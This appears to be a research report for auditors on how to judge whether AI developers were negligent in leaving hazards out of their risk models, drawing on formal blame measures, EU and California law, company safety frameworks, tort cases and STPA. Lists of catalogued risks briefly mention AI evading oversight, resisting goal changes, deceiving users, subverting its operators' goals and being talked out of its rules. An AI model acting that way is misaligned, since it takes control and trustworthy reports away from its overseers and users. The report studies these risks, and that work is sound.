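Chockler and Halpern's main example avoids that result. A doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies from this side effect, which the medical literature documents well. Chockler and Halpern give no figures, so the ones used here are invented. In this version, 30 per cent of such patients have high blood pressure, anyone who reads the literature will be 90 per cent sure the drug is dangerous, and the drug, if dangerous, always kills a patient with high blood pressure.

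| Situation | Responsibility | Doctor's actual beliefs | Had the doctor read the literature | Had the doctor also found high blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug safe, pressure normal | 0 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Drug safe, pressure high | 0 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Drug dangerous, pressure normal | 0 | Not considered | 0.63 | 0 |
| Drug dangerous, pressure high | 1 | Not considered | 0.27 | 0.90 |
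| **Degree of blame** | | **0** | **0.27** | **0.90** |

Under the doctor's actual beliefs, the sum is 0.70 × 0 + 0.30 × 0 = 0. If the doctor had read the literature and measured the patient's blood pressure, the sum would be 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 for the same action and the same death.

The lawyer in the example makes two claims: the doctor should have known about the side effect, and should therefore have measured the patient's blood pressure. If the court accepts only the first claim, as in the middle column, the degree of blame is 0.27. If it accepts both, the degree of blame more than triples. An AI developer faces the same two kinds of claim, one about expert knowledge and one about testing.

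A third possible epistemic state is the doctor's after the patient dies. Suppose the doctor had read the literature but had not measured the patient's blood pressure, and that in each of the three harmless situations the patient had a 5 per cent chance of dying from something else. After the death, the probability that the drug was responsible rises from 0.27 to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.73 × 0.05), or about 0.88. According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories have treated each of the three states as relevant. The actual state matters for intent, and the state the doctor should have had matters for negligence.

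What is known after an event can help a court decide what caused an injury, but care should be judged by what could be known beforehand. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. A cold costs the neighbour $300, so before anyone falls ill, the expected damage from spraying is $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one in three chance that the spraying caused it, so the expected damage rises to $100, even though Joe's spraying was no more careless. An auditor who arrives after an accident therefore has to reconstruct what could be known before it.

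### When avoiding the harm was expensive

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame ignores what else the agent could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the chosen action, a, with each alternative, a′. They first calculate how much more likely the chosen action made the outcome:

δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr(φ if the agent does a) − Pr(φ if the agent does a′)).

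They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost more:

db_N(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0))/N.

Here c is the expected cost of an action, and N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. Cost is a strong excuse when N is small, but it becomes almost irrelevant as N grows. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate the discount with Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, yet few people would blame him.

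The pharmacy developer's decision not to hire a specialist pharmacist is a second example. In the case with a 20 per cent chance of finding a hazard, releasing the assistant without the review carries a 2 per cent risk of injury, compared with zero after the review and any repair, so δ = 0.02. The review and repair cost $70,000 on average. If N is $1 million, the degree of blameworthiness is 0.02 × 930,000/1,000,000 = 0.0186. If N is $100,000, it falls to 0.02 × 30,000/100,000 = 0.006.

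Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the size of the discount is "somewhat subjective" and expect N to depend on the situation, which is a weakness for an auditor. Their formula, unlike the Hand formula, does not include the size of the loss. A 2 per cent risk of a rash and a 2 per cent risk of death get the same score unless the auditor chooses a larger N for the death. The score is therefore more useful for comparing two alternatives to the same decision than for deciding whether a developer was careless.

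The comparison also has to concern the outcome for which blame is being assigned. In another of their examples, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it cannot save five of them but cuts the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. Someone who leaves the lever alone is not blameworthy for the five deaths but, if pulling it has no downside, has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth. Likewise, an auditor cannot blame a developer for a kidney injury by pointing to a better allergy check it could have built.

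### When the harm would have happened anyway

A developer might argue that a rival was about to release an equally dangerous assistant, so its own release made no difference to patients. If it was certain of this, δ is 0 and so is its blameworthiness. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, rejects this kind of excuse. Under his definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if the agent controlled the action, the action caused the outcome, and one of two things was true of the agent's beliefs:

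1. The agent believed that another action would have made the outcome less likely.
2. The agent believed that another action would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause.

The first is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's comparison without the cost. Beckers adds the second for cases such as a firing squad whose members all have live bullets and are each certain that the others will shoot. No member's choice affects the prisoner's chance of dying, so the first condition would clear them all, which Beckers finds unacceptable. The second condition makes each member responsible, because each could have avoided being a cause of the death by not firing.

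Beckers gives the second condition a lesser role because it can conflict with the first. An assassin might think there is a 60 per cent chance that a colleague will set off a bomb. If he flips his own switch, the explosion becomes certain, but the way the bomb is wired cuts the probability that his choice will be the cause from 60 to 40 per cent. That reduction does not excuse him. Beckers therefore compares the probability of the outcome first, and considers the probability of causing it only when the outcome is equally likely under each option.

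Beckers defines responsibility, which he says must be established before anyone can assign blame. His definition leaves out the burden of the alternatives and whether the outcome was good or bad. He also wrote it for an AI system that acts, so an auditor has to apply it instead to the company that built the system. A more serious difficulty is that Beckers introduces responsibility as depending partly on what the agent should have been able to foresee, but his formal definition uses what the agent actually believed. Under a literal reading, a doctor who fails to foresee a harm because he never read the medical literature is not responsible for it.

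In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) instead judge each party by what it ought to have known. They consider systems like the pharmacy assistant, which decides the easy cases and passes the uncertain ones to a person. Suppose the assistant wrongly approves a refill that the pharmacist would also have approved. Qi and colleagues still assign responsibility to the assistant and to whoever designed the rule for passing cases on, because a responsible system should always consider whether human review might help. A negligence claim based on the failure to pass that request to the pharmacist would probably fail on factual cause. An auditor does not have to prove factual cause, so Qi and colleagues' approach suits an audit better.

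### A missing variable and a probability of zero

In the table, two entries for the doctor's actual beliefs are marked "not considered". Replacing them with zeros would leave the degree of blame at 0, so the formula gives the same result for a doctor who considered the danger and ruled it out as for one who never thought of it. An auditor needs to distinguish these two cases, just as they need to distinguish exclusions from omissions.

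Economists call the second doctor's condition unawareness. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) distinguishes it from assigning zero probability by how someone responds to a question such as "Have you considered that patients may have weak kidneys?" The question contains no evidence, so a developer who had given the possibility a probability of zero has no reason to change its mind. A developer who was unaware of the possibility realises that something was missing and may reconsider.

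An auditor can also use documents to tell whether a developer gave a hazard zero probability or was unaware of it. In *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024), a person is aware of an event exactly when they are aware of its opposite. A developer who gives kidney injuries a probability of zero must therefore be certain that none will occur, and may have written that down. A developer who is unaware of kidney injuries has no belief either way. A note reading "none of these drugs depends on kidney function" is evidence of awareness even if it is wrong. Documents written before the accident are better evidence than interviews, because asking staff about a hazard makes them aware of it.

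Neither kind of developer can correct the mistake by ordinary Bayesian updating, which revises each probability by multiplying it by a factor that depends on how well the possibility fits the evidence. A probability of zero stays at zero, and an unaware developer has no probability to multiply. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a way to handle both cases. They build the list of possible states from the available actions and their consequences, with each state assigning one consequence to every action. Two actions and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. If the person discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states.

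Karni and Vierø distinguish this kind of discovery from finding a new link between things already known. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but not the connection. Karni and Vierø model finding such a link as a possibility's probability rising from zero, not as growing awareness. *Tort Liability and Unawareness* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2024) applies the same model to accident law but counts a missing link as unawareness too. Many gaps in hazard models are missing links. The pharmacy developer knew about refills and injuries but never considered that weak kidneys could connect them.

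Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities when a new one is added. Suppose the developer put the probability of no injury at 98 per cent and of an allergic reaction at 2 per cent. It then learns about kidney injuries and assigns them 5 per cent. The old possibilities share the remaining 95 per cent in the same proportions as before, so they fall to 93.1 and 1.9 per cent. But the rule doesn't determine whether kidney injuries should get 5 per cent or 0.5, and the developer's blame for a kidney injury depends on that figure. Chakravarty and colleagues supply the missing probability by assuming that the outcomes of different activities are independent, which is reasonable for some products but not for others.

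Philosophers have also objected to the part of the rule that keeps the old proportions. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, deny that rationality always requires it, and Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction would repair it. In the pharmacy example, the developer might learn about kidney injuries and realise that some cases it had recorded as allergic reactions were really kidney injuries, so allergies should lose more probability than the rule allows. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes settling how the list of possibilities changes before assigning any new probabilities. Schipper (2025) goes further and allows a person who becomes aware of something new to abandon their old probabilities altogether. That could be the right response to a serious omission,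 since a team that overlooked kidney function may have misjudged other things.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid these problems by assuming, "for ease of exposition", that all the models an agent considers contain the same variables. Beckers makes the same assumption. An auditor can still use their formulas by replacing the developer's set of models with a set in which every model includes kidney function. The formulas cannot represent a developer that suspects its list of variables is incomplete but does not know what is missing.

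### Choosing the beliefs

None of the formulas determines what the developer should have known. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner write that users can "plug in whatever probability distribution we consider most appropriate". In Chockler and Halpern's example, the lawyer has to persuade the court to use the better-informed state. The auditor has to take the missing variables from outside sources that establish what a competent developer would list. The auditor can then calculate how much the blame depends on each variable, as with the blood pressure test.

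Setting out the beliefs can clarify a dispute even without agreed numbers. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, describes applying the approach to the case of "baby P", a child who died of abuse and neglect that social services and an examining doctor had missed. She and her colleagues modelled what each party knew and did not know, then tried to quantify the blame. Chockler accepts that the legal system does not share these definitions, but recommends them as a guide to legal inquiry.

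Court decisions can also settle part of what later developers should know. Chakravarty and colleagues argue that this gives negligence an advantage over strict liability. Any lawsuit over a new danger alerts other companies to it, but a court that sets a standard of care also tells them something about how likely the harm is. They assume in their model that courts state the standard precisely, but acknowledge that real standards may be vaguer.

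*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) analyses corporate knowledge by looking at the systems a company uses to find things out. It treats negligence as a systemic failure to exercise due care, and recklessness as relying on a process despite clear evidence that it is unreliable. Under this approach, an auditor would ask which searches a reasonable developer would have run and what they would have found. Searches are easier to check than a developer's state of mind because they leave records and an auditor can repeat them.

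## Sources that fix what a competent developer would list

The simplest way to show that a developer should have thought of a hazard is to find people who had already written about it. An auditor can look in laws and codes, technical standards, catalogues of risks, incident records, published research and other developers' documents. The auditor then lists each variable or hazard with its source and the date the source became available to developers.

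A source's date matters because a later discovery cannot show that an earlier omission was careless. Suppose the developer in the invented pharmacy example released its assistant on 1 March 2026, and an auditor finds four variables missing from the hazard model. The sources and dates in this table are invented too.

| Missing variable | Source | Date | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | Label of a drug that the assistant can renew | 2014 | Strong: old, specific and familiar to any pharmacist |
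| Users who talk the assistant out of its rules | Catalogue of attacks on language models | 2023 | Good evidence that people knew of the danger, weaker evidence that it mattered for refills |
| Two patients sharing one account | A single conference paper | January 2026 | Weak: few people had read it by March |
| Requests written in Spanish | News report about a rival's assistant | May 2026 | None for the release, but relevant to whether the developer should have kept the assistant running unchanged |

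### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has published one of the most detailed official lists. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that describes one way to comply.

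The Code is voluntary. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the Act. However, the Code's objectives, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Meta refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later, and models released before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

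The part that concerns hazard models is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under Measure 2.1, a provider identifies risks in four steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that the model could pose, under five headings in Appendix 1.1: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. It analyses the nature of each risk (Appendix 1.2) and the factors that could give rise to it (Appendix 1.3).
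3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.
4. It adds four risks from Appendix 1.4, whatever it decided in step 3.

In step 1, the provider must consider general research, incidents and near misses, information about similar models, and anything relevant that the EU's AI Office has told it. Appendix 1.1 also lists examples the provider must draw on, including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, discrimination, democratic processes and non-human welfare. A provider that never considered mental health has therefore skipped part of the process, even if it would later have decided the risk was not systemic.

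Under Appendix 1.2, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Six other features also count toward that classification, including how fast the harm could happen and how hard it would be to reverse.

For an auditor, Appendix 1.3 is the most useful part, because its 37 entries are close to being variables in a causal model.

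| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: what the model can do | 14 | Manipulating people, using tools, evading human oversight |
| Propensities: what it tends to do | 10 | Making things up, discriminating, resisting changes to its goals |
| Affordances and context: how people deploy it | 13 | Number of users, level of human oversight, interaction with other AI systems |

The Commission describes the 37 entries as non-exhaustive, so considering all of them is not enough. But a developer whose hazard model has no variable for the number of users, or for how closely anyone supervises the AI model, should be able to explain why.

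The four risks that every provider must include are:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm.** The model makes such attacks or accidents easier or worse.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

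Manipulation has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. A chatbot that makes individual users more anxious without anyone intending it is closer to the mental health example in Appendix 1.1 than to manipulation.

For each risk a developer names, Measure 2.2 requires scenarios in an "appropriate" number and level of detail, and Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling, which traces how the risk could lead to harm. A developer that only lists "loss of control" has met neither requirement. But "appropriate" gives providers a lot of discretion, and two careful auditors could disagree about whether three scenarios are enough.

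Measure 3.2 addresses unlisted risks by requiring providers to include open-ended testing in their model evaluations, so that testers can find behaviour they didn't already suspect. An auditor can check who did this testing, how long they had, and whether anything they found was added to the hazard model. Under Appendix 3.4, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

The Code often requires more than the reasonable-developer standard does. Signatories must use "state of the art" methods for risk modelling, which the European Commission defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". CSET also judged that the chapter went far beyond what the industry was doing in July 2025. An auditor can hold a company that signed the Code to this higher standard, because the company promised to meet it. If a company didn't sign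 and its hazard model leaves out something the Code requires, the auditor can conclude that the information was available, but not that every competent developer would have used it.

The Code also leaves out many ordinary harms. It covers models, not the products that other companies build with them, although providers should consider foreseeable uses. Kidney damage in a single pharmacy patient is also far below the scale of a systemic risk. The provider's reasons for dropping a risk in step 3 may be hard to find. Measure 7.3 requires a report that describes the search and justifies the risks identified, but it does not expressly require a reason for each risk rejected. The report goes to the AI Office, and providers have to publish only a summary, and only under limited conditions.

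### Article 9 and California's SB 53

Article 9 of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as certain medical devices or software that screens job applicants. Providers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must also estimate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, add any risks that emerge after the system is on sale, and consider whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable groups. Article 9 doesn't list specific hazards, so an auditor still needs other sources to show which risks were foreseeable.

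The duties in Article 9 of the EU AI Act do not yet apply. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An auditor therefore can't call an omission in a 2026 release a breach of Article 9. But the text has been public since 2024, so a developer would struggle to argue that nobody had suggested considering misuse or children.

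California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, how they use outside evaluators, and how they incorporate recognised standards and the industry's agreed best practices. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

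- The model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

An auditor can use SB 53 to identify a large developer that has ignored one of the dangers the law lists, but not one that has ignored manipulation, which the law doesn't list separately. The auditor also has to check the right document. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, the company handles SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in separate compliance frameworks, so a gap in the policy may not be a gap in the company's hazard model.

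### Standards, catalogues, incidents and research

Technical standards are better at describing a sound process than at naming hazards. The main risk-management standards for AI are ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, both from 2023. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), they mainly address AI systems built for a single task and largely predate general-purpose models. ISO/IEC 23894 lists some sources of risk, such as a complex environment, hardware problems and a lack of transparency, but a developer could consider all of these and still overlook users who persuade a chatbot to break its rules.

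Standards from the field where people will use the system can be more helpful. A developer of medical software can consult ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices. The US standards agency NIST has also published a profile for generative AI. Ziosi and colleagues credit it with drawing attention to risks from human behaviour, including misuse and unsafe repurposing.

Catalogues of AI risks name many hazards. The AI Risk Repository and IBM's AI Risk Atlas collect risks of many kinds, the OWASP Top 10 covers security weaknesses, and MITRE ATLAS covers the tactics of people who attack AI systems. An auditor can use a dated version of a catalogue to show that a type of risk had been named by then. Koessler and Schuett, whose work Ziosi and colleagues discuss, warn that a catalogue may give a false sense of completeness. But an auditor who treated every entry as compulsory would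 fail every developer, since no team can investigate hundreds of risks in equal depth. A missing entry therefore matters little unless the risk applies to the developer's system.

Unlike catalogues, incident records give evidence that something has actually gone wrong. The best-known collections are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many databases rely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent events that attract public attention and can under-represent those that are most likely or most severe. They also can't contain a kind of incident that hasn't happened yet. An entry is therefore good evidence that a hazard was foreseeable, but a missing entry does little to show that it was unforeseeable. The auditor should record when the report became public, which may be long after the event.

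Hazards usually appear in published research before they appear in any other source, which makes research valuable. It is also easy to misuse, because almost every hazard has probably been suggested in some paper, and a competent developer cannot act on all of them. A result that several groups have repeated counts for more than a single warning. The developer's own research counts most, because it shows what the company knew. It can also add a risk to the list quickly. For example, an Anthropic policy described an AI system trying to subvert its operators' goals as a future risk, and a couple of months later the company published a paper demonstrating that behaviour in its own model.

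### What eight companies listed

Competitors' documents show what they thought was worth writing down. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the published safety frameworks of eight companies with the EU Code. The table gives the main risks each company listed and how it looked for unknown risks. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find weaknesses, and a bug bounty is a reward for outsiders who report them.

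| Company and version | Main risks listed | Search for unknown risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | CBRN weapons; AI that does AI research by itself; cyber operations, still under evaluation | No stated search for new types of risk before release, though red-teaming and bug bounties might find some |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical harm; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement; further research on areas including long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological harm | Adversarial testing, red-teaming and bug bounties |
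| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN, cyber and manipulation misuse; AI research; misalignment (AI pursuing unintended goals), as an exploratory category | A promise to keep assessing other areas, and early-warning tests |
| Meta, July 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | Workshops with experts, then new tests for whatever they identify |
| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | No dedicated process, but an emphasis on realistic test environments |
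| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | No published framework found | No published framework found |

Meta's process is the easiest to audit, because its workshops produce records and the framework specifies what should follow from them. Red-teaming and bug bounties are good at finding new ways to cause a harm the company already has in mind, but are less likely to reveal a type of harm that nobody told the testers to look for.

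Anthropic is the only company the institute quotes explaining why it left out a named risk. It recognised that highly persuasive AI could be dangerous, but after consulting experts it decided that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. An auditor can examine that reason. OpenAI and Meta instead published general tests for which risks to include. Meta included a scenario only if it was plausible, catastrophic, new and irreparable. A reader can use those tests to guess why a risk is missing but can't tell whether the company considered it. DeepMind attributed its choice of risks to "early research" and described no formal method.

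All five frameworks covered chemical or biological weapons and cyberattacks in some form. Only DeepMind's treated manipulation as a separate category, although xAI's did consider whether its model tended to deceive users. An auditor who required only what most companies listed would therefore leave out manipulation, even though the EU had made it one of the four compulsory risks in July 2025, two months before DeepMind's framework came out.

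A more basic limitation is that these documents deal only with catastrophes, which OpenAI's framework defines as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that omits everyday injuries from such a framework may cover them elsewhere, for example in its usage policy. Even within this scope, Ziosi and colleagues found that many frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and cover how people will deploy it less systematically. The three companies without published frameworks may have internal hazard models, but an auditor can't learn anything about common practice from them. Listing a risk also doesn't prove that a company tested for it. CSET cites a report in which fewer than half of the companies reviewed had reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism.

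### What changed in 2026

Companies revise these frameworks often, so an auditor needs the version that was in force when the system came out. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The July version sets thresholds for four dangers:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon
- helping well-resourced teams to develop new ones
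- misaligned AI systems that people rely on in high-stakes settings
- AI that automates research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself

Misalignment now has its own threshold, whereas the Future of Life Institute's summary of the May 2025 version did not list it among the main risks. Cyber operations, persuasion, and nuclear and radiological weapons have no threshold.

Anthropic also changed how it accounts for risks it doesn't assess. In its March 2025 policy, it promised a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk. Under its July 2026 policy, it instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must state its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. The new promise is more modest but much easier to check, because an auditor can apply the published criteria to a missing risk and see whether it should have been included.

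The policy also provides for outside reviewers, but requires them only when a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has also been able to request a review, according to the list of changes in Anthropic (2026). Reviewers consider whether the report contains enough information to assess "the identified risks" and whether its reasoning is sound. They can criticise a missing risk as a flaw in the reasoning, but their instructions don't specifically tell them to look for one.

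### Is the science too unsettled to blame anyone?

Some critics consider company frameworks as a group too weak to serve as a benchmark. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. They argue that mature industries assume they have probably missed something important and plan for it, while AI companies rely on someone noticing a specific problem in time. The petroleum industry, for instance, often separates "known" risks, which it has documented and either accepted or planned for, from "unknown" risks, which it did not expect. Its investigators use accidents and near misses to turn unknown risks into known ones.

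Collman and colleagues use persuasion as their main example. They accept that a company could leave out a risk after showing that its probability was below a stated figure, but not on the grounds that the company doesn't understand the risk, because poor understanding makes a risk harder to dismiss. They also want companies to estimate the total risk from everything left out, including things nobody has thought of. They expect superintelligent AI to end in disaster and suspect that honest figures would show that the companies should stop, but their argument about persuasion does not depend on that view.

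The usual reply is that AI lacks the settled science other industries rely on. Ziosi and colleagues describe a field that changes too fast for a stable consensus and has little accident history. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour, but nobody has the data to set a comparable figure for a chatbot. Techniques such as HAZOP can also work poorly for AI, because engineers designed them for systems with clear limits and predictable behaviour.

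A developer can fairly say that it could not calculate the probability of mass manipulation, but that doesn't excuse failing to list manipulation, since listing a risk requires only that someone has thought of it. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar distinction when they sort the field's unsolved problems by cause. They attribute the difficulty of finding unknown risks and complex interactions to the poor fit between AI and established methods, but they class the neglect of deployment conditions and of how people interact with AI as a shortcoming in implementation. An auditor should therefore be more forgiving of a missed interaction between two AI systems than of a missing variable for who will use the product.

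### When a whole industry leaves something out

US courts have held since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that following industry custom is not a complete defence, so a developer could not rely solely on the fact that its competitors also failed to list a hazard. The tugboat owners in that case had not fitted their boats with radio receivers, and the crews missed weather reports about an approaching storm. Some tugs carried radios, but the industry had no general custom of carrying them. Learned Hand, who later decided *Carroll Towing*, found the owners negligent. He wrote that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

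Custom still counts as evidence. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys a fairly small set of reported cases and concludes that following a standard almost never settles a case and that departing from one is rarely enough by itself. Courts consider what the standard is supposed to prove, whether it applies to this defendant and this risk, whether it reflects what people knew at the time, and whether a reliable expert presents it. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the judge let Tesla cite an industry standard that classifies levels of driving automation, but the jury still ordered the company to pay more than $240 million.

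Laws carry more weight than custom, but mainly when a defendant has broken them. Breaking a safety law can establish carelessness if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. The violation must also be logically connected to the alleged carelessness. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a New York court refused to infer that a practitioner had treated a patient carelessly just because he had no medical licence. Similarly, ignoring the EU Code's rules on reporting incidents would not show that a developer was careless about kidney function. Obeying a law does not usually protect a defendant, because courts treat legal requirements as a minimum.

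Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to carry less weight than older ones. An industry custom deserves respect mainly because it reflects what the industry has learned from experience, and AI companies and regulators are writing standards before they have much experience. An auditor therefore has less reason to conclude that a developer was careful because it followed a standard, or careless because it didn't.

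If developers all miss the same hazard, an auditor's reference list made from their documents will miss it too. Suppose each of five developers has a 30 per cent chance of missing a certain hazard. The chance that all five miss it is about 0.2 per cent (0.3⁵) if they work independently, but 30 per cent if four of them copy the first. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, and there are signs of copying. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and these frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53 and the EU AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI also consult the same industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, when choosing which risks to cover. An auditor should therefore not count agreement between five companies and a law as six independent opinions.

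The auditor's sources should also include people who have never worked in AI. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), neighbours repeatedly warned a man that his hayrick could catch fire. He disagreed, and the court held him liable when it burned. For the developer of a pharmacy system, the equivalent of these neighbours would be pharmacists, kidney specialists and patients. Measure 3.1 of the EU Code suggests gathering information through methods such as interviews with lay people and consultations with vulnerable groups. If none of these sources mentions a hazard, the auditor has to examine whether a competent analysis of the system's design would have revealed it.

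## STPA: finding gaps by tracing who controls what

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) lets an auditor look for hazards in a system's design, including ones that no law, standard or competitor has listed. The auditor maps who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back, then works out how each instruction could lead to harm.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The Mars Polar Lander was supposed to shut down its engines as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. This noise was normal, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, so the software treated it as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors, legs and software each worked as specified, but together they caused the accident. The *STPA Handbook* uses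 this case to show that an accident can happen when no part has failed.

A less serious example comes from Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

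Many older methods start from a system's parts. In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), for example, the analyst lists the parts or process steps and works out how each could fail. An analyst who examined the ferry and the anti-theft device separately might find nothing wrong with either.

In STPA, safety is a problem of control. A controller is a person, team or program that gives instructions to achieve a goal. Its instructions are called control actions, and the information it gets back is called feedback. It has a process model, which is its picture of what it controls. The lander's software had a wrong process model when it registered a landing while the craft was still in the air.

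According to the handbook, whenever analysts compared STPA with older methods, STPA found every scenario the older methods found, and many more, at a much lower cost. Some of these analysts did not know that the system they were studying had already had an accident, and only STPA led them to the cause. This was a good test because hindsight could not help them. But the handbook gives no figures, its authors developed the method, and it refers readers to STPA workshops for the details, so an auditor should treat the claim as promising but not settled.

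### The four steps

1. **Losses and hazards.** The analyst asks the people affected which losses they want to prevent, then lists the states of the system that could lead to them. The handbook recommends no more than about ten hazards, and warns against words like "unsafe", which don't tell anyone what to look for.
2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram with the controllers that have most authority at the top. Arrows pointing down are control actions, and arrows pointing up are feedback.
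3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each control action, the analyst looks for situations in which it would lead to a hazard.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst works out why each unsafe control action might happen, and why a correct instruction might have no effect.

In the third step, the analyst checks four ways a control action can be unsafe. The handbook illustrates them with an aircraft's automatic brakes. The last column applies them to a pharmacist who can put a refill on hold while checking it.

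| How the action is unsafe | Automatic brakes | Pharmacist's hold |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The brakes stay off after landing | The pharmacist does not hold a refill that conflicts with another drug |
| Given | The brakes come on during a normal take-off | The pharmacist holds a refill that the patient needs that day |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The brakes come on too long after touchdown | The pharmacist holds the refill after the patient has collected it |
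| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed down enough | The pharmacist ends the hold before reading the patient's full record |

Each entry includes the circumstances, because braking is dangerous during take-off but essential after landing. Without them, engineers wouldn't know when to prevent braking.

### Working through the prescription assistant

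In the invented pharmacy example, the developer's only hazard is a refill that conflicts with the patient's other drugs, allergies or dose limit, and the pharmacist is the only safeguard. An auditor who starts from that hazard might draw this control structure:

| Controller | Control action | What it controls | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy managers | Set staffing and targets for waiting times | Pharmacist | Average waiting time |
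| Developer | Sets the rule for which requests to pass on | Assistant | Share of requests passed on |
| Assistant | Approves a refill | Dispensing counter | None after approval |
| Pharmacist | Holds, releases or refuses a refill | Dispensing counter | The request and the patient's record |

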